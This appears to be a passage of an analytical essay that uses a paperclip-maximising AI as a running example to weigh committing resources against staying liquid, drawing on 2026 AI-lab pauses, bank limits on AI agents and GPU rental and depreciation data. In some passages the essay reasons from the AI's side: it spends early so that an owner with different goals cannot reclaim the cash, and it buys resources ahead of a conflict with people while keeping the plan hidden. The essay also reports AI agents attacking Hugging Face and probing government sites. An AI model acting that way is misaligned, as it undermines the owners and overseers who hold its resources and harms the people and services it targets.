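The AI should also consider how the rival will respond. It should keep a flexible reserve against a rival that looks for gaps in its defenses, and commit openly against one that would stay away from a site already taken. Sometimes it can commit and stay flexible at once, by making a small commitment that protects a larger choice. For example, if it could reserve the clip site with a deposit on the first day, it could let the rest of its stock grow for five years. This would beat building at once as long as the deposit was less than about 18% of its stock.

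### AI developers in 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026, when they had to decide whether to pause even though their rivals might not. Decisions by firms are weak evidence of how an AI system would choose, but these ones are a useful test of the reasoning behind racing.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

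Preemption helps explain why a developer would commit to pausing only if it had a significant lead. A firm a year ahead can pause for three months and still be first, while a firm level with its rivals may lose its place. But if every developer followed this rule, closely matched firms would have no commitment to pause, however dangerous their systems became, because none would have a significant lead.

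Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals to agree. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

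A simple race model ignores that haste can make the prize worth less, which is one likely reason for these pauses. A model that attacks other companies is worth less to its developer and may bring lawsuits or regulation, whereas the better clip site is just as good however hastily an AI claims it. By Bernanke's rule, a firm should accept a few weeks' delay if that gives it a fair chance of avoiding a large enough mistake.

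Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for joint restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that step, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

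Two AIs that agreed to build after five years would make 232 units between them, compared with 220 if they raced, but each could still gain by building a month early. AI developers that agree to slow down have the same incentive to cheat. Evaluators inside the companies would make it easier to detect a firm that broke such an agreement, though they couldn't punish it. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, restraint is more likely to last if the other firms could catch up quickly, because a firm that broke the agreement would then gain little.

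## How convertible money and compute are

The paperclip AI's 10% conversion loss was an assumption. If the AI could turn cash and computers into a factory without loss, it would have much less reason to hurry than if it lost half of them in the conversion.

### The case for staying liquid

Suppose conversion costs 1% and the AI waits a month before building, so it makes 98.2 units over ten years instead of 100. The wait is worthwhile if there is even a 2% chance of learning during that month that the factory it was about to build would never work, provided it has an equally good plan to switch to. Few agents could be 98% sure of everything a ten-year plan depends on, so even an AI that is certain of its goal could have a good reason to pause briefly with its resources in a form that any plan can use. Tarsney counts resources among the clear ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its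 goals, and the AI would keep nearly all of that power during the month.

The argument works much better for a month than for years. Waiting costs output even if conversion is free, and the AI's holdings may also lose value in the meantime. If they lose a share d each year, an AI that waits t years makes

10 × (1 − c) × (1 − d)^t × (T − t)

units. With c at 1% and d at 20%, waiting a month costs less than 4 units, but waiting a year costs about 29.

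### Who owns an AI's money

Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains that under US law an AI can manage assets but can't own them, and that the law has to assign everything an AI agent does to a person or a company.

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee explicitly ban legal personhood for AI. The bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems weren't legal persons before, but they stop judges from granting that status later. They also leave open whether AI agents could run a company, which is itself a legal person and can own things. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers and from holding title to property or financial accounts.

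The paperclip AI's cash therefore belongs to somebody else. This makes little difference if the owner also wants clips. If the AI's goal differs from the owner's, the owner may notice and take the cash back, much like a rival who can seize only the uncommitted stock. The owner could also close a factory, but would recover much less. A 10% chance of losing the cash this way in the first year would cut the value of a one-year wait from 81 units to 73, which gives an AI with its own goals an extra reason to spend early.

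### Getting a payment through

An AI with permission to spend still needs someone to carry out the payment. In October 2026, several large American financial firms made it harder for AI agents to move customers' money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and move money. JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow agents to read some account data through approved services. Wells Fargo instead allows agents access at the customer's risk, under terms that take effect on 24 November.

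The banks were worried about fraud, but also that agents would make it too easy to move money. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, warned that agents could automatically move household savings out of checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Among sellers, Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse assistant, and Delta and Yelp have shut out AI agents.

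An agent that acts openly for a customer can still buy many ordinary things. Visa (2026) says agents now book travel, reorder inventory, and buy data and computing power for people and businesses. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Visa requires the company that provides the agent to register with the network, verify the customer's instructions and enforce the limits the customer has set.

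Card fees take a smaller share of large payments than of small ones. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, with settlement in one to three business days. The fee is about 3% of a $10,000 order, but about 30 times the price of a one-cent order.

For very small purchases, agents can use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as it requests it. The payments are in *stablecoins*, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million of x402 payments since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from AI agents, and agents were spending roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. At the March 2026 contract price, that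 would rent three to six of Nvidia's H100 chips. Hodge acknowledges that his test may miss agents that pay the same service the same price every time.

The choice of things to buy is also limited. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 280 days of x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them. A catalogue listed 25,163 offers on Base, but these led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10. About 85% of the payments were fictitious or stayed within a linked group of accounts. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of the $44.1 million paid to a named service, though as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine.

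Stablecoins also leave an AI dependent on human institutions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that stablecoins depend on national currencies, on the large banks that hold the reserves, and on a few issuers under government oversight. Hodge found that one stablecoin, USDC, accounted for 99.6% of x402 payments by value.

This matters most to an AI that expects a serious conflict with people. A bank balance is useful because banks honour it and sellers accept it, and a conflict could end both. The AI's conversion loss on money might then approach 100% when it needed the money most. An AI planning for such a conflict would do better to buy what it needs beforehand, but that would commit its money well before the plan could succeed and might reveal the plan.

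### Buying in a shortage

Even a buyer with plenty of money can't always get what they need quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a shortage in early 2026 of GPUs for rent, the processors that train and run most AI models. Half of the providers the firm asked for a group of 64 H100s or H200s had sold out completely, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. If the paperclip AI had kept cash and then needed computers to run its factory, it would have made about 4 fewer units of clips because of a five-month delay.

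Prices rose as well. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so the same cash bought 28% less computing time after five months. Prices for immediate use can move faster. Tunguz reports that the newer B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, so a dollar bought less than half as much time.

In that market, holding cash was a poor way to preserve the option of using computers later. SemiAnalysis reported that customers who had rented chips on demand, with no long contract, refused to give them back even after prices rose. Customers who gave up their chips might not have been able to rent them again.

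A large enough buyer can cause such a price rise by itself. If its purchases push up the average price it pays by a share m, its money buys only 1/(1 + m) of what it would have bought at the old price. A 25% rise therefore means a conversion loss of 20%. An AI that wants one clip factory won't affect the price of steel, but one that wants a tenth of the world's steel wire surely will. Convertibility falls as holdings grow, which is a reason to doubt that a very powerful AI could keep its power in cash.

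### What the same chips can do

Computers are much easier to repurpose than to sell. The same GPUs can train a model, run copies of an AI, search for better factory designs or serve paying customers. Switching between these uses mostly means loading different software, so the loss in value can be close to zero.

Chips don't suit every job equally well. Some large models run best on the newest linked systems, while SemiAnalysis found that H100s could be the best value for training. But old chips stay useful for some work for a long time. Nvidia's V100, released almost ten years ago, can still run some mid-sized language models, according to the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

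Computers built for a single calculation are less convertible than general-purpose ones. *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025) cites an estimate that Bitcoin-mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, because competitors kept producing machines that used less power. A miner can do little else with outdated equipment.

For some goals, convertibility in use is all that matters. Bostrom's AI that calculates decimals of pi needs computers for its final goal, so it should buy chips and start calculating. The paperclip AI can use computers to design and run a factory, but it eventually has to pay for steel, and to do that it must sell the computers, rent them out or borrow against them.

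GPUs are almost useless outside a data centre because they need power, cooling and network connections. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a report on the Chinese market, describes a move from cabinets that draw 7 to 10 kilowatts to liquid-cooled ones that draw 20. It also reports that builders can't expand the power supply as fast as companies can add computers. A buyer without spare power may therefore have no use for chips at any price. US export controls on advanced chips also rule out some foreign buyers.

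### What computing power has cost

The price of renting an H100 for an hour has fallen and risen steeply within about three years. Latent Space put the original price at about $4.70 in 2023, and described a later glut in which customers could rent the chips at close to cost. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, gives figures from the data firm Silicon Data for the recovery. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports the most recent price, from the GPU rental company Nebius.

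| Date | H100 price per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $4.70 | early rental price | Latent Space |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | nearly $3 | market figure | 聯合新聞網 |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius list price, on demand | Asianet Newsable |

The table mixes different kinds of price, so it exaggerates or understates some of the changes, but the direction is clear. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures in October 2026 that show the same rise, though two news reports of them disagree about its size. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian article gives 143% and 54%. It also reports that H100 rents had first fallen about 23%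 below their January level, and that H200 rents dropped by about a quarter partway through their climb. An AI that had to sell or rent out its computers in a particular month could have done much better or worse than the yearly figures suggest.

The shortage of chips seems to have affected H100 rents more than the arrival of better chips did. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that new chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells could generate 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces) per second on leading models as the H100's generation did a year earlier. H100 rents rose anyway, because customers wanted more of every kind of chip.

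Rental prices have risen for newer GPUs but fallen for the oldest. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks median on-demand prices for three groups of GPUs. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. For still older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. The providers and models on offer changed over that time, so these aren't prices for the same machines throughout.

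### How fast computers lose value

Company accounts give another estimate of d, because a firm spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. In a 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research, Alphabet, Microsoft and the GPU rental company CoreWeave used six years, Lambda Labs five and Nebius four. If the cost is spread evenly, a six-year life implies a loss of 17% of the purchase price each year, and a four-year life implies 25%.

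The companies have revised these figures in different directions. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes a filing in which Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five from January 2025. Behind the Balance Sheet quotes one in which Oracle raised its figure from five years to six. Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation expense by $2.29 billion over the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs.

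Critics distrust longer estimates of hardware's useful life because they raise reported profits. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an argument that AI hardware's real economic life is nearer three years than five or six. At three years, the hardware would lose about a third of its purchase price each year.

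GPU rents in 2026 count against Burry, at least for now. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than a straight-line decline over six years would imply. But one year of shortage can't show what a chip will earn in its fifth year, when many more new chips may be available. Depreciation of 17% to 33% a year still seems a reasonable range for an AI that has no particular reason to expect a shortage.

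### Selling, renting out and borrowing

Evidence on resale is poor. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found new A100 cards listed at about $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, 22% to 35% less. A Reddit commenter reported used cards at $2,000 to $4,000, or 60% to 83% less than new. Laurent warns that such asking prices don't establish a discount for the whole market. They are also what a buyer pays, and someone who sells to a dealer gets less. For an AI that sells its computers to pay for a clip factory, c could plausibly be from 20% to 80%.

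Owners can rent out servers instead of selling them, but rent brings in money slowly. SMM reported that an H100 server in China was offered for 3.4 million yuan when the highest rent for that model in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan a month. At that rent, an owner would need 40 months to recover the price, not counting power and upkeep. A year's rent is 30% of the price, which might roughly offset depreciation. SMM cautions that a single quote isn't enough to establish the market price.

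An owner can also borrow against its GPUs. In July 2026, Nebius raised about $775 million in debt backed by GPUs already in operation and by contracted customer payments. Nebius kept the chips, but an AI that borrowed this way would need customers as well as hardware, and it would have to repay the loan.

All these routes work much better for one holder than for everyone at once. Suppose the resale price varies inversely with the square of the number of chips on offer. A seller who adds 1% to that number lowers the price by only about 2%. If many owners sell together and double the number on offer, the price falls by 75%.

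Owners of GPUs may well try to sell at the same time. A slump in demand for AI would hurt all of them, so each would have trouble finding a buyer, like Pindyck's steel company. If several AIs accumulated computers for the same number of years and then turned to production together, they would cause a slump themselves.

### Whether buying compute is a commitment

An AI that buys computers only partly commits its resources. Like the solar panels in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, computers are hard to turn back into money but can serve many goals.

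That makes chips a good hedge only if all the plans an agent might adopt need computing. An AI that can't decide between making clips and making springs, and already has enough computers for either, would gain nothing from buying more and would lose part of their value when it sold the extra ones to build the factory. But an AI that might soon need to train a large model would have to secure chips early to keep that option, because providers are sold out.

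Larger compute purchases are more like commitments. SemiAnalysis describes the biggest rental deals as four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Smaller AI companies were also seeking terms of more than four years and agreeing to pay over 20% in advance. A five-year contract covers half of the paperclip AI's horizon.

A customer that wants to leave a rental contract early can sometimes sublet, as some did in early 2026. If an AI rented H100s at $2.35 an hour and had to sublet them after the price fell back to $1.70, it would recover 72% of what it still owed. It would make a profit if the price had risen, but it is more likely to want to leave when demand is weak.

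Buildings commit companies for longer than chips do. In February, Fortune (2026) reported $662 billion of data-centre commitments by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet. One company had leases it couldn't cancel, with terms of one to 25 years. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), a report from the credit-rating agency Moody's, says that data-centre leases in the United States used to run for 10 to 15 years. AI is leading companies to sign shorter leases that match the life of the chips and include an option to renew. Landlords often get a financial backstop in return, so the companies are in effect paying for the right to leave.

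### The running example with these figures

The ranges below are separate for money and computers. For cash, c is between zero and the 3% card fee, and the yearly loss of up to 3% when supplies are steady is an assumption. In the second row, the 28% loss of purchasing power in the H100 market is counted as a full year's loss, although it took only five months. The last two rows assume that the AI leaves its computers idle and then sells them. The final row also assumes that resale prices rise as fast as H100 rents did in 2026.

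| What the AI holds | c | Yearly change in value | Units after waiting a month | Units after waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, for goods in steady supply | 0–3% | −3% to 0 | 96–99 | 85–90 |
| Cash, for goods as scarce as H100 time | 0–3% | −28% | 94–97 | 63–65 |
| Computers, with ordinary depreciation | 20–80% | −33% to −17% | 19–78 | 12–60 |
| Computers, in a year like 2026 | 20–80% | +35% to +54% | 20–82 | 24–111 |

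Building at once yields 100 units, and holding cash for a month first yields 1 to 6 fewer. The case for staying liquid therefore holds for money over short periods, when the AI has a cooperative owner and isn't trying to buy a large part of the market. It doesn't hold for computers that the AI would have to sell. Most of the loss on computers comes from the sale itself, so waiting only a month doesn't avoid it.

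The original assumption of a 10% loss was too high for ordinary cash purchases and too low for selling computers, which changes what an uncertain AI should do. An AI that is 70% sure its owners want clips, and will learn the answer in a year, expects 70 units from building a clip factory today. It should wait if it can hold cash and buy its factory later in a steady market. It shouldn't buy computers in the meantime unless it has work for them or good reason to expect a shortage.

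The 111 units in the last row are more than the AI would make by building at once, but that result depends on knowing in advance that prices would rise. An AI that bought computers in January 2026 as a store of value would have had good reason to regret it by March, after H100 rents had dropped by about 23%.
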